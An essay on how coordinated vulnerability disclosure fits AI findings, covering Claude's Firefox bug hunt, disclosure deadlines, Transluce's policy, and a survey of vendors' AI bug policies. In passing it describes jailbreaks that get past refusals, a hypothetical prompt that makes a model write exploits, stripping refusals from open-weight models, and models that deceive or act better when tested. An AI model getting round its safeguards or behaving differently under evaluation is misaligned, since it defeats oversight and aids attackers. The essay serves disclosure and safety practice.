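# Hazardous AI findings with no vendor to notify: when the danger is a capability and not a bug

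## What vulnerability disclosure assumes: a flaw, an owner and a fix

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is the usual way of handling a security flaw in software. Whoever finds the flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix, and publishes afterwards. AI researchers have adopted the practice, and much of its vocabulary, for findings about dangerous AI models. It fits some of those findings well and others badly, and a project from early 2026 produced one finding of each kind.

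*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic used their model Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code of the Firefox browser. After twenty minutes, the model flagged a memory error of a kind that can let an attacker overwrite data with malicious content. Mozilla makes Firefox, so the team knew whom to notify. After three people confirmed the error, the team filed it in Mozilla's issue tracker with a description and a proposed patch. Over two weeks, the team found 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Mozilla released most of the fixes in Firefox 148.

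The team then tested whether the model could turn the same flaws into working attacks. It succeeded with two of them, over several hundred runs that cost about $4,000, and only in a test environment where the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences. The result is modest, but while Mozilla could patch the 22 flaws, that would not reduce the model's ability to attack the next one. Anthropic can limit what its own model will do for users, but not what other developers' models will do. An outsider who found a model doing such work at an expert's level, or the equivalent in biology, would have found something far more serious than a browser bug, and might not know of anyone who could fix it.

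### From discovery to publication

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988 and maintains a handbook on the subject, the *CERT Guide to CVD*. Its summary chapter, *CVD in a Nutshell*, sets out the roles. The finder discovers the vulnerability, and the reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, who created or maintains the product. The deployer, who can be a hospital's IT department or anyone with a phone, has to install the patch or take some other protective step. A coordinator helps these people respond together, which matters most when several vendors share a flaw or a vendor does not answer.

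The work itself goes roughly like this:

1. The finder comes across a flaw and works out how to reproduce it.
2. The reporter sends it privately to the vendor, through a security address or a restricted entry in an issue tracker.
3. The vendor checks that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is (validation and triage, in the handbook's terms).
4. The vendor writes and tests a fix, or looks for a way to limit the damage if no fix is possible.
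5. The vendor, the reporter or a coordinator publishes the flaw and its remedy.
6. Deployers apply the remedy to the systems they run.

The embargo is the period between the private report and publication. Practitioners disagree about who else should hear of the flaw during this time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to inform anyone it trusts who can contribute to the solution, including vendors whose own products are not vulnerable and operators of critical infrastructure that it thinks are at risk. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, turns down requests for early access by default. Google Project Zero (2019) explains in its disclosure FAQ that sharing under embargo has led to a greater risk of leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

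Two international standards cover the vendor's side. ISO/IEC 29147 (ISO, 2018) gives guidelines for receiving reports and telling users about remedies, while ISO/IEC 30111 covers the steps in between. ISO/IEC 29147 applies to vendors who choose to practise disclosure, so it does not cover a hazard with no vendor. A revision has been under way since at least October 2025, but its registered scope still consists of requirements and recommendations to vendors about their products and services.

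### How long the embargo lasts

CERT/CC publishes vulnerabilities 45 days after they are first reported, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC (2000) announced this rule on a security mailing list in October 2000, and it still holds. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or the threat is especially serious, and later if the remedy means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It doesn't always wait for a patch because, in its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible way to disclose them often feel they have to go public to make the vendor act.

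Project Zero adopted deadlines after a similar experience. For over a decade its researchers had let vendors set the timetable, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. It settled on 90 days, and from 2021 it added up to 30 more days after a fix so that users had time to install it. Project Zero ended that arrangement on 13 November 2026 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It now publishes 90 days after the report, with or without a fix, and will cut the period to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

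Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) three days later. For reports made from 1 January 2027, the company will shorten its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. Both organisations use a seven-day window when attackers are already exploiting a flaw.

Deadlines appear to have worked, at least by Project Zero's own count. By July 2025 it had recorded 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day rule and had published only 95 of them without a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. But Project Zero is a famous Google team, and it concedes that some vendors have prioritized the bugs it reports over those reported by others.

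### When the vendor is missing or silent

CVD has procedures for vendors who do not reply. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, some reporters warn the vendor and then publish an advisory themselves. Reporters can also ask CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC then tries to verify the report, decides whether to take the case and tries to reach the vendor. It starts planning publication 45 days after its first attempt at contact, so a vendor's silence does not stop the process. Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence, where it used to wait 30.

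A vendor may also reply that the report is invalid, or that it cannot or will not fix the problem. Project Zero then publishes the technical details, marks the issue "WontFix" and adds its own assessment of the vendor's reply. The reasoning is that if the vendor does not regard the matter as a security flaw, there is no reason to keep it secret.

All of these routes end in publication. For ordinary software, that makes sense even when nobody will ever write a patch, because readers can switch off a feature, put the device behind a firewall or stop using it. The 2017 edition of CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* includes the heading "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix". But this fallback was never designed for the finding that a model can help with a serious crime. The readers most able to act on that finding may be criminals, so it is unclear whether publishing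 it does any good.

### Four assumptions

The practice rests on four things being true of a finding, and each of them makes a different part of the process work.

A report can be checked because the defect is specific. Mozilla's engineers told Ben Asher and colleagues that they had come to trust the submissions because of their minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and candidate patches, each of which points to a particular place in the code. A specific defect also helps the vendor tell when the work is finished, since it can run the test case again and see whether the crash has gone. Even so, Project Zero often exchanges several messages with a vendor before the two agree that a bug is fixed, and under its new policy it has stopped making publication depend on the answer. Specificity also limits how much publication helps attackers. Project Zero has long argued that its reports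 usually reveal one link in a chain of flaws, so an attacker would still have to do a good deal of further research to use one.

Vulnerability disclosure assumes that someone owns the product. Project Zero sends its reports to the vendor or open-source project responsible for developing the fix, but many AI findings have no such recipient. Deadlines also depend on ownership. The threat to publish in 90 days puts pressure on a company that can change the product and whose customers will be annoyed if it doesn't. The same threat puts pressure on nobody in particular when it is addressed to a research field or to five competing developers at once.

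An embargo keeps users unaware of a danger to them, and the justification is that somebody is fixing it in the meantime. When the fix is slow, finders extend the embargo because they still expect one. Project Zero waited 216 days before disclosing Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors, and Anthropic promises to negotiate a timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in technical specifications. If no fix is coming, the finder needs another reason to stay silent and another way to decide how long.

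That expectation is already under strain in ordinary software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 vulnerabilities that it had reported to 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026. It knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. This figure is not directly comparable to Project Zero's record, because many of the reports may be recent and maintainers may have patched flaws without telling Anthropic. Still, even when a fix is technically possible, someone needs time to write it or at least review it.

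Last, the fix has to reach users before most attackers act. Willis (2025) wrote in an earlier Project Zero announcement that a vulnerability is only fixed for the end user when they install the update. The 30 extra days in Project Zero's old policy gave users time to update, on the theory that attackers who had not read the details would be slow to work them out.

AI has now undermined the theory. Attackers can use language models to compare the patched code with the old and reconstruct the flaw, so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay between patch and attack as zero, calling this a reasonable if imperfect model. Anthropic writes that the old norms assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same bug, and that neither is still true. It reports seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the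 old 90 days was still useful.

The response has been to shorten deadlines, and security researchers are divided over this. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will "burn out and give up". The same article cites the security firm VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities discovered in 2026, more than double the total for 2025. Before the change, vendors had told Project Zero they worried that some of them would miss an impossible deadline and then stop trying to meet it, so the cuts come in stages.

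The four assumptions can fail separately. An abandoned router may have a specific, easily repaired flaw but no owner. A flaw built into a chip has an owner, but the owner may be unable to fix it. A finder who knows which assumption has failed can tell which part of the routine still works.

### GPT-2 and the borrowed vocabulary

AI developers began to use the language of disclosure before they had much that resembled a vulnerability. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could extend a short prompt into several paragraphs of plausible prose. Fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, the company withheld the full model and published a much smaller version. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for roughly what security researchers now call CVD. OpenAI released larger versions in stages, and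 the full model that November. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, was among the researchers who criticised the approach.

The name fitted loosely. The worry about GPT-2 came from its ability to write fluent text, which OpenAI had built it to do, and not from a defect. OpenAI was both finder and vendor. Nobody was preparing a patch during those nine months, and OpenAI and others used the time to study how people might misuse the model. Later writers, including Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, doubted whether the security analogy holds for AI at all, but the vocabulary stayed in use.

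OpenAI was worried about a capability, which is a task that a model can perform whether or not its developer allows users to ask for it. Fluent writing and finding bugs are also both dual-use, meaning the same skill serves legitimate work and serious harm. The search that found 22 flaws for Mozilla to repair would have let a criminal exploit them, and no retraining could remove the harmful use while leaving the legitimate one fully intact.

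Developers therefore leave most capabilities in place and put safeguards around them. They train the model to refuse certain requests, screen questions and answers with separate filters, or restrict some functions to people whose identity they have checked. When a safeguard fails, for example because a user has found wording that gets past the refusal, the finding looks much like a software bug, because somebody owns the safeguard and can usually improve it.

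That holds only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and alter it, including by training it not to refuse requests. The developer can release a safer version but cannot recall the copies, so OpenAI could not have reversed its release of the full GPT-2 in November 2019.

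How much this matters depends on uplift, the amount a system adds to someone's ability to do harm. An impressive capability can give little uplift if the same help is available through a web search or if the people who would misuse it are already better at the task. The two Firefox attacks show why uplift is hard to infer from a test result. The exploits were crude and worked only with the browser's sandbox removed, so a practised attacker would probably have learned little from them, though a beginner might have learned more. Ben Asher and colleagues measured what the model could do, but didn't test how much it would help either person.

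## Deciding whether a finding is a bug, a safeguard failure or a capability

Findings about AI systems tend to arrive mixed together. One test log might show a user talking a model out of a refusal, the model breaking into a server, and the flaw in the server that let it in. A finder who reports all of this as a single "vulnerability" will send much of it to people who can do nothing about it. It helps to sort the material first, and five types cover most cases:

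- A software flaw is a defect in ordinary code, like the memory errors in Firefox.
- A safeguard failure is a case where a developer's measures against harmful help do not work.
- A behavioural flaw is an undesirable tendency of the model itself, such as flattery or deception, which may have no specific patch.
- An intended competence is a capability that the developer wanted, or that came along with skills it wanted, and that also lends itself to serious harm.
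- A general method is a technique that works with many models, or with no AI at all.

### Four questions

The procedure below for telling these types apart is a synthesis, not an official standard. Its most important part, the question about a specific fix, comes from Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. Transluce is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A finder asks, in this order:

1. Does the behaviour depart from what the developer said the system would do?
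2. Can a specific change remove the hazard and leave the legitimate use intact?
3. Does the hazard survive a move to another model or product?
4. Does one party control every affected copy?

The order of the questions matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. Investigators will find it hard to judge a repair before they settle what the system should have done, and they can't say who controls the affected copies before they find out which models have the problem.

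Developers describe how a model should behave in system cards (reports that accompany a new model), terms of use and technical documentation. The finder checks whether the behaviour contradicts anything in these documents. It does if the developer has written that the model refuses to produce attack code for ordinary users and the model produces some. If the developer sells the model as a tool for finding security flaws, a model that finds one is behaving as described, however alarming the result.

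A developer can avoid departures from its promises by promising very little. Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust*, proposed that the documentation of a public model should state which problems its developer will not address. One of their sample entries describes a language model with no protections, for which prompt injection (inserting hostile instructions into the text a model reads) is out of scope. Such an attack would not contradict anything the developer had said, but it could still do a lot of damage. Whether a finding departs from the developer's promises therefore helps to identify its type but does not show how dangerous it is.

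The documentation can also be wrong. Suppose a system card reports that a model failed an expert-level biology test, and a finder shows that it passes with better instructions. The model's behavior does, in a sense, depart from its documentation, and the developer should correct the card. But correcting the card wouldn't change what the model can do, so the finding is still a capability.

The question about a specific change covers both whether it would remove the hazard and whether it would preserve legitimate use. Mozilla's patches removed the flaws and left Firefox working. Blocking every question about computer security would also remove some hazard, but it would deny help to people who defend networks for a living. Blocking only the exact prompt in a report would preserve legitimate use but probably fix very little, since a slight rewording might work just as well. Transluce sometimes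 withholds a few of the attack strings it has found so that it can check later whether the developer has fixed the wider problem rather than just the reported strings.

For many capabilities, no change passes both halves of the test. Sidhpurwala and colleagues observe that making a model safer may mean limiting its capabilities, and they suspect that an industry focused on rapid progress will be unwilling to accept those limits.

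Hazards often carry over from one AI system to another. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*, the researcher Ruth Appel calls flaws "transferable" because a flaw in one system can turn up in others with similar training. A finder should still test whether it does where possible. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, warns in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. A hazard in a model can also be absent from a product that uses it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues give the example of a model that generates unsafe images from some prompts. An application that never uses the model for images does not have that vulnerability.

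When a finding applies to several companies' models, whether the companies have anything to repair depends on what the models have in common. If the same wording gets past the refusals of four companies' models, each company has something to repair, but if all those models can find flaws in browsers, there may be nothing to repair.

Control is easiest to establish for a hosted model, which runs only on the computers of its developer or a few cloud companies. Mozilla does not control the copies of Firefox on people's laptops, but it can send them an update, which is nearly as good for this purpose. The developer of an open-weight model cannot send updates to copies that people have already downloaded.

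### How the answers sort a finding

The table shows the usual pattern for each type. Real findings will not always match a row exactly.

| Type | Departs from what the developer said? | Specific change that spares legitimate use? | Survives a move? | One party controls every copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | Yes | Usually | Only to products that share the code | Rarely, but the maker can often send an update |
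| Safeguard failure | Yes | Often, at least in part | Sometimes | Yes if one company hosts the model, no if the weights are open |
| Behavioural flaw | Usually | Often not | Often | Same as for a safeguard failure |
| Intended competence | No | No | Yes, to models of similar ability | Only while a single developer has it and keeps the weights private |
| General method | No | No | Yes, widely | No |

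A finding's category depends mostly on whether the system departs from what its developer intended and whether somebody can repair it. Software flaws and safeguard failures are both repairable departures. The finder can tell them apart by whether the failure was in a piece of code or in a refusal, filter or access rule. A behavioural flaw is also a departure, but the developer may not know how to repair it. Companies do not set out to build models that flatter or deceive their users, but they can't fix such a model by deleting a line of code, because no single line causes the behaviour.

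Competences and methods are easy to confuse because both spread and neither has a patch. One test is to imagine that every model able to do the task has disappeared. The competence would disappear with them, but a method would remain because people could still read its description and apply it to later models. For example, a training technique that strips the refusals from any open-weight model is a method. Developers own the models it affects, but nobody owns the technique.

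The finder can use the remaining two answers to judge how far a repair would reach. A safeguard failure in one hosted model is close to the ordinary case that CVD was made for. Even if the prompt and the harmful answer are identical, the same failure in an open-weight model is a different problem because the developer can repair only the next release.

### Transluce's two categories

Transluce last updated its policy on 27 August 2026, as version 1.0. It is unusual in making the existence of a fix part of the definition of a vulnerability. To count as a "security vulnerability", a finding must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

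1. It is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could exploit it and gain meaningful uplift, so that it could reasonably lead to concrete harm in the near term.
3. A specific technical fix exists, and the developer could feasibly carry it out.

Ordinary cybersecurity flaws generally qualify. They threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, so they could expose its data, corrupt it or stop the system from working. Transluce also includes a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses, those that are most severe and least disputed. Some of these involve high-priority dangers such as offensive cyber or biological capabilities. Others apply so broadly that people could use them for such purposes, as with a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject.

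Most of what Transluce finds goes into a separate category of behavioural flaws. This category includes sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), manipulation, deception, extremism, hate speech, the sexual grooming of minors and the way models respond to users' mental health problems. It also includes less severe safeguard weaknesses, but not all the problems in it are minor. With many of these flaws, people may disagree about where the problem begins, criminals may gain little from hearing about it, or nobody may know how to fix it.

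Developers generally hear about a security vulnerability before the public does, usually by no more than 60 days. For a behavioural flaw, Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose it at all and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a reasonable and specific fix exists, or whether the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem that nobody can do much about in the near term. It also considers whether the affected companies are likely to fix the flaw during the notice period, and whether keeping it private in the meantime would help or harm public safety.

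That last factor can reverse the usual case for an embargo. If a chatbot responds badly to people in crisis, users and parents can switch to another one as soon as they know, and the news helps an attacker very little. Two months of silence would protect the developer's reputation while users remained at risk. Transluce says it wants to preserve its freedom to publish and developers' incentive to fix their products, and an automatic embargo on every flaw would weaken both.

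Intended capabilities have no obvious place in this scheme. A model's skill at finding software flaws fails the first condition, because defenders want it, and the third, because no specific fix exists. It is also hard to call a behavioural flaw, since the model is behaving as its developer hoped. The factors for behavioural flaws still help somewhat. A developer is unlikely to fix a capability during a notice period, so advance notice has to serve some other purpose. Malicious actors might well learn something from the announcement, so the argument for immediate publication is much weaker than it is for a chatbot that flatters its users. Transluce also keeps a general exception for information whose release would foreseeably do more harm than good.

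### What AEF-1 asks of evaluators

Transluce designed the policy to be consistent with requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators titled *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce, it requires evaluators to publish and implement a responsible disclosure policy covering vulnerabilities they discover during their evaluations. Publishing the rules beforehand lets developers see what treatment to expect and lets outsiders check whether the evaluator later reclassified an embarrassing finding.

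As described, though, the requirement lets each evaluator decide what counts as a vulnerability. A group that defined the word narrowly could comply without saying what it would do if it discovered a dangerous capability.

The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose launch event featured speakers from Transluce and several other evaluation groups. According to NPR, the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also Transluce's head of governance. Because the groups behind the standard and the policy overlap, Transluce's compliance with AEF-1 is not much of an independent endorsement of the standard's categories.

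Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest. The standard's checklist includes a question about whether evaluation staff also work for the company being evaluated, but he says it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He cites an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, and the evaluators could still answer "No". He also argues that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's wish for future access. These criticisms matter for disclosure because much of the behavioural category depends on judgement, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to find that a developer deserves advance notice.

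Contracts can restrict disclosure more directly. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on AI companies to rely on outside evaluators who keep full editorial control. Yet Transluce's policy makes an exception for binding agreements, including non-disclosure agreements that it may sign in return for privileged access. In those cases, Transluce promises only a good-faith effort to follow the spirit of the policy. Evaluators with privileged access have the best chance of discovering a new capability early, but they may be the least free to decide whom to tell.

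### An earlier division: security and safety

In 2024, Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat instead distinguished AI security vulnerabilities from AI safety hazards. They defined a vulnerability as a flaw that results from an exploitable weakness and negatively affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some part of an AI system. They defined a hazard as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Typical examples are biased decisions and harmful content.

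One paper argued that security vulnerabilities and safety hazards need parallel but separate processes. A security vulnerability exists from the moment somebody builds it into the software or model, even if nobody has exploited it yet. A safety hazard can emerge years later, because expectations about acceptable output vary between societies and change over time. Security problems need specialists in networks and attacks on machine learning, while safety problems may also need ethicists, policymakers and the public. For safety hazards, the paper proposed a numbering system like the one security researchers use for software flaws, a central committee to run it, and a panel to settle disputes between reporters and developers.

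Sidhpurwala and colleagues sort findings by what has gone wrong, while Transluce also considers whether anyone can fix it, and this difference affects real reports. A tendency to deceive users would be a safety hazard under the 2024 scheme whether or not a fix existed, but under Transluce's division, finding a reliable fix would strengthen the case for telling the developer first.

A capability the developer intended mostly falls outside the 2024 definitions. It is neither unexpected nor outside the model's scope, and a model that helps its user attack somebody else's server loses no confidentiality, integrity or availability of its own. One odd exception is that the paper's examples of lost confidentiality include output that could cause widespread damage, where the information is not generally available or public. Dangerous biological advice could qualify if the model's documentation said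 it should not reveal such things, but the same advice from a model without that documentation would not count as a vulnerability.

### One finding, taken apart

Suppose a university researcher is testing a language model that runs on the developer's own computers. The developer has said that the model will not write working attacks for ordinary users. The researcher finds a prompt that gets past this restriction, gives the model the source code of a file-compression library that thousands of programs use, and leaves it running overnight. By morning the model has found five flaws in the library and written working attacks for two of them.

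The five flaws are a matter for the library's maintainers. They would exist even if nobody had built the model, and a patch can remove each one without inconveniencing anybody. The researcher can report them in the ordinary way, without explaining how the model came to cooperate. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws of this kind and commits the company to reporting vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software, including through AI agents, to the vendors and open-source maintainers. The many programs that contain the library will also need the new version, and coordinators are used to handling such updates.

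The prompt should go to the model's developer, which said the model would refuse and which can adjust the training or add a filter. If the same prompt works on other companies' models, those companies need to know too. Transluce's policy allows for this when Transluce believes a vulnerability may transfer, and it also covers companies that host the affected systems. Getting such a report accepted can be difficult. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe inconsistent channels and companies with an incentive to play down the severity of reports. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for AI companies, and Barton-Cooper has tried to report jailbreaks himself, so both know the problem first-hand and have a stake in changing it.

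The model's capability to find flaws in other libraries remains after the maintainers have patched this one and the developer has blocked the prompt. Customers permitted to use the model for security work will continue to do so, as the developer intends. The researcher can tell the developer, who may already know and may decide to limit access further, but cannot expect a fix from anyone. If several other companies have models of similar ability, or expect to have them soon, no single recipient of the report can remove the hazard.

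A single crash proves that a flaw exists, but it takes more evidence to show that a model is good at finding flaws. If the model finds five in one library, the library might be unusually badly written, or the model might have seen a discussion of the same flaws in training. The researcher would want to test the model on other software and see what a skilled person finds in the same code with ordinary tools. Without that comparison, the researcher can conclude little about uplift. Meanwhile, the bug reports should go out, since the maintainers have no reason to wait for a study of the model.

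Some researchers will also have built software that divides the task into steps for the model, runs tests and feeds the results back. If this software makes many models much better at writing attacks, it is a general method, and the researcher may be the only person responsible for it for now.

Small changes to the example would alter the result. If the developer sold the model as an attack tool for anyone to use, there would be no safeguard failure, only the flaws and the model's competence. If the model's weights were public, the prompt would hardly matter, because anyone could train the model to stop refusing. In either case, the five flaws would still need patching, and more urgently, because more people could repeat the search.

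### Whether the outcome is all that matters

A sceptic could say that these labels don't matter, because someone whose hospital has lost its records to an attacker does not care whether the attacker used a jailbreak, an open-weight model or a tool working as advertised.

Security researchers hold a more careful version of this view. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an "outcome-oriented" position on AI vulnerabilities, which holds that how a system fails matters less than whether the failure violates a security property. For example, an attacker might leak sensitive data through an SQL injection, by entering database commands in an input field, or through an injection against a language model, by doing something similar with ordinary words. On the outcome-oriented position, either attack reveals a vulnerability if it leaks the data.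 The paper also describes the opposing view, that AI vulnerabilities may be special because they exploit both the rules a model has inferred from data and generative abilities that traditional security analysis did not consider.

The outcome-oriented view is right about the leak. The victim's data has been exposed, the system has an owner, and a vendor should not be able to reject the report because the attack used English. The view is also a good guide to urgency, since a capability can be more dangerous than any of the flaws it uncovers.

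But the example works because the failure and the harm occur in the same system. When a model finds flaws in a compression library, the model's own security properties are intact and the harm falls on other people's computers. Judged by those properties, the model has no vulnerability, and calling it vulnerable because of the eventual harm would not identify anything its developer could repair. Even with the leak, the mechanism matters to whoever has to repair it. Programmers know how to fix an SQL injection flaw, but Piao and colleagues list whether models can be "patched" among the open questions. The label also affects whether anyone will accept the report, because vendors' policies cover jailbreaks much less often than violations of ordinary security goals.

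A finder should decide how quickly to act based on the harm a finding could cause, and use its type only to decide where to report it. A developer who replies "that's a capability, not a vulnerability" may be correct, but the capability may still be very dangerous.

### Whether every capability has an owner

A more serious objection is that every capability is in a model that some company trained, and that company can restrict the model, retrain it or decline to release it. On this view, the finding does have a vendor, but the vendor prefers not to act.

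Developers' own practice supports this. NPR reports that when a model appears very capable in hacking or biology, its developer may make it decline certain tasks for the general public. When evaluators find undesirable behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, a developer may disclose the behaviour or postpone the release. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 because of what it could do, not because of a bug. A finder who doesn't contact the developer because they assume nobody can help may be giving up the most effective option.

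The objection is strongest when one developer is well ahead of the others and keeps its weights private. That company controls every copy of the capability while its lead lasts. A private report could lead it to restrict access within days, which might prevent more harm than most software patches do.

Restricting a model to vetted users, withholding it and retraining it can all be sensible decisions. They differ from a fix because somebody has to decide how much legitimate use to give up, and to revisit that decision as conditions change. Restricting access leaves the capability available to vetted users, and to anyone who steals an account or misleads the people doing the vetting. Withholding the model prevents its misuse, but also stops legitimate uses, such as software maintainers searching their own code for flaws. Retraining is less precise than it seems, because finding a dangerous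 bug depends on understanding code in general, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

The other difficulty is that competitors can develop the same capability. If another developer reaches the same level three months later, the first company's restrictions have delayed wider access by three months. Releasing a model's weights openly removes even that delay. The extra time may be very useful to defenders, but the developer is still one of several parties to notify, and it can't end the problem the way Mozilla could end a problem in its own code.

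Every model has an owner, at least until its weights are public, and that owner can often reduce a hazard but not remove it. The finder should normally tell the owner, but should not assume that a reply means the hazard has been fixed.

### Where the types overlap

A safeguard failure has to be judged together with the capability behind it. A prompt that gets a weak model to discuss dangerous biology may produce nothing but confident errors. If the developer puts a much stronger model behind the same safeguard, the same prompt could become an emergency. Transluce's definition reflects this by counting safeguard weaknesses as security vulnerabilities mainly when they give access to something severe. A finding can therefore change category when the developer releases a new model, so an old jailbreak that the developer dismissed as trivial may deserve a second report.

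Whether a finding can be fixed is also a matter of degree. Transluce names universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, yet the third condition in its definition requires a specific and feasible fix. A developer may be able to block one universal jailbreak but not the next, and a jailbreak of an open-weight model may have no effective fix. The definition, if read strictly, would exclude some of the cases that Transluce most wants to treat as urgent. Someone who finds such a jailbreak would do better to report the particular technique to the developer as a safeguard failure and treat the lack of any general defence as a separate finding.

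Prompt injection blurs the older division between security and safety. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that security specialists usually regard it as their concern, but that it can lead a model to produce toxic content or reveal personal information, which are safety harms. They suggest that the security and safety teams should exchange information about such cases, and that reporters who can't tell which team they need should be able to leave that decision to the developer.

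Some behavioural flaws are also useful abilities. Transluce's behavioural category includes evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. This can ruin a safety test, because the model may behave better during the test than it does elsewhere. But it probably draws on the same skill that lets a model work out from a few lines of text whether it is helping a student, a lawyer or a programmer. Training a model to behave the same way whether or not it is being tested might be a specific change that spares legitimate use, but training it not to notice tests might interfere with that use.

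## When the vendor says the product works as designed

A finder can classify a finding correctly, send it to the right company and still be told that the product works as designed. For a dangerous capability, that reply may well be accurate. Companies also give it for jailbreaks, invented facts and harmful answers, where it is more debatable. Piao and colleagues read the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies to learn how often they turn such reports away, and why.

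### What 264 vendors will accept

The sample came from product lists that Gartner, a market research company, publishes in nine AI-related categories. It included makers of large models, companies that build applications on those models, and companies that sell tools for training and data analysis. For each company, the team searched bug bounty platforms (which pay people for reporting flaws), the standard file in which websites list a security contact, and the wider web. They found policies for 168 companies. The other 96 (36%) had no public way to report a vulnerability, not even an email address. The team may have missed a few channels, but someone trying to report a vulnerability would probably have missed them too.

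Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI risks. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant passages into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 randomly chosen units, and their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). But one author then labelled the other 322 units alone.

The table shows how often the policies put some common types of report in or out of scope. Model extraction means copying a model by querying it, and hallucination means stating invented facts.

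| Type of report | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Acting without authorization | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These shares are calculated from the counts because the paper's text gives both 14% and 17% for hallucination and both 42% and 45% for harmful output. The counts are so small that one more company in the hallucination group would double its share from 14% to 29%. They also cover only companies' written rules, not their decisions on actual reports.

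Companies generally accept reports that somebody can read another customer's data, but they are much less willing to take reports about what a model writes. The full table has no named category for dangerous capabilities. The closest is harmful output, on which the policies split almost evenly.

Only seven companies reject all AI reports, while 115 accept vulnerability reports but do not address AI in their policies. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is one of the 115, yet it has patched a flaw that let attackers run code through a prompt injection. A finder should send the report even if a company's policy doesn't mention AI.

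### Why companies turn reports down

Piao and colleagues counted the reasons that companies gave for excluding AI reports:

- The report shows no demonstrable impact (eight companies).
- The model is behaving as expected (seven).
- Nobody can reproduce the result reliably (five).
- The risk is low (four).
- The company cannot patch the problem (two).

A finder can sometimes overcome the first and third of these with more work. More work is unlikely to persuade Skyscanner, a travel company that describes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models", because more examples would only show behavior it already accepts. GitHub presents low risk as a trade-off between security and usability, and a finder can at least dispute that judgement.

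OpenAI says that problems with models are not standalone vulnerabilities that it can fix directly, and that solving them usually takes a lot of research. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because stopping them completely may be infeasible. The point about sessions makes sense when a user has persuaded a chatbot to swear, but much less sense when the danger is a capability. Somebody who uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital also stays within their own session, but the attack would still harm the hospital.

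Google also remarks in its policy that abuse risks are "often inherent to product features", and Piao and colleagues took their title from this phrase. Google was explaining why it had set up a separate channel for such reports, though the remark sounds dismissive on its own.

Piao and colleagues argue in the companies' favour that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive messages. That comparison seems fair for many complaints about content, but it is less convincing for a model that does difficult work for the user. Such a model might find out where the victim of a threatening letter lives, whereas a spell-checker can only tidy up the letter.

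They are also uneasy about where this reasoning leads. A company that says it can't fix a problem directly is admitting that it sells a product with a permanent weakness. They compare this to the older software industry's habit, which the security engineer Ross Anderson described as "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version three".

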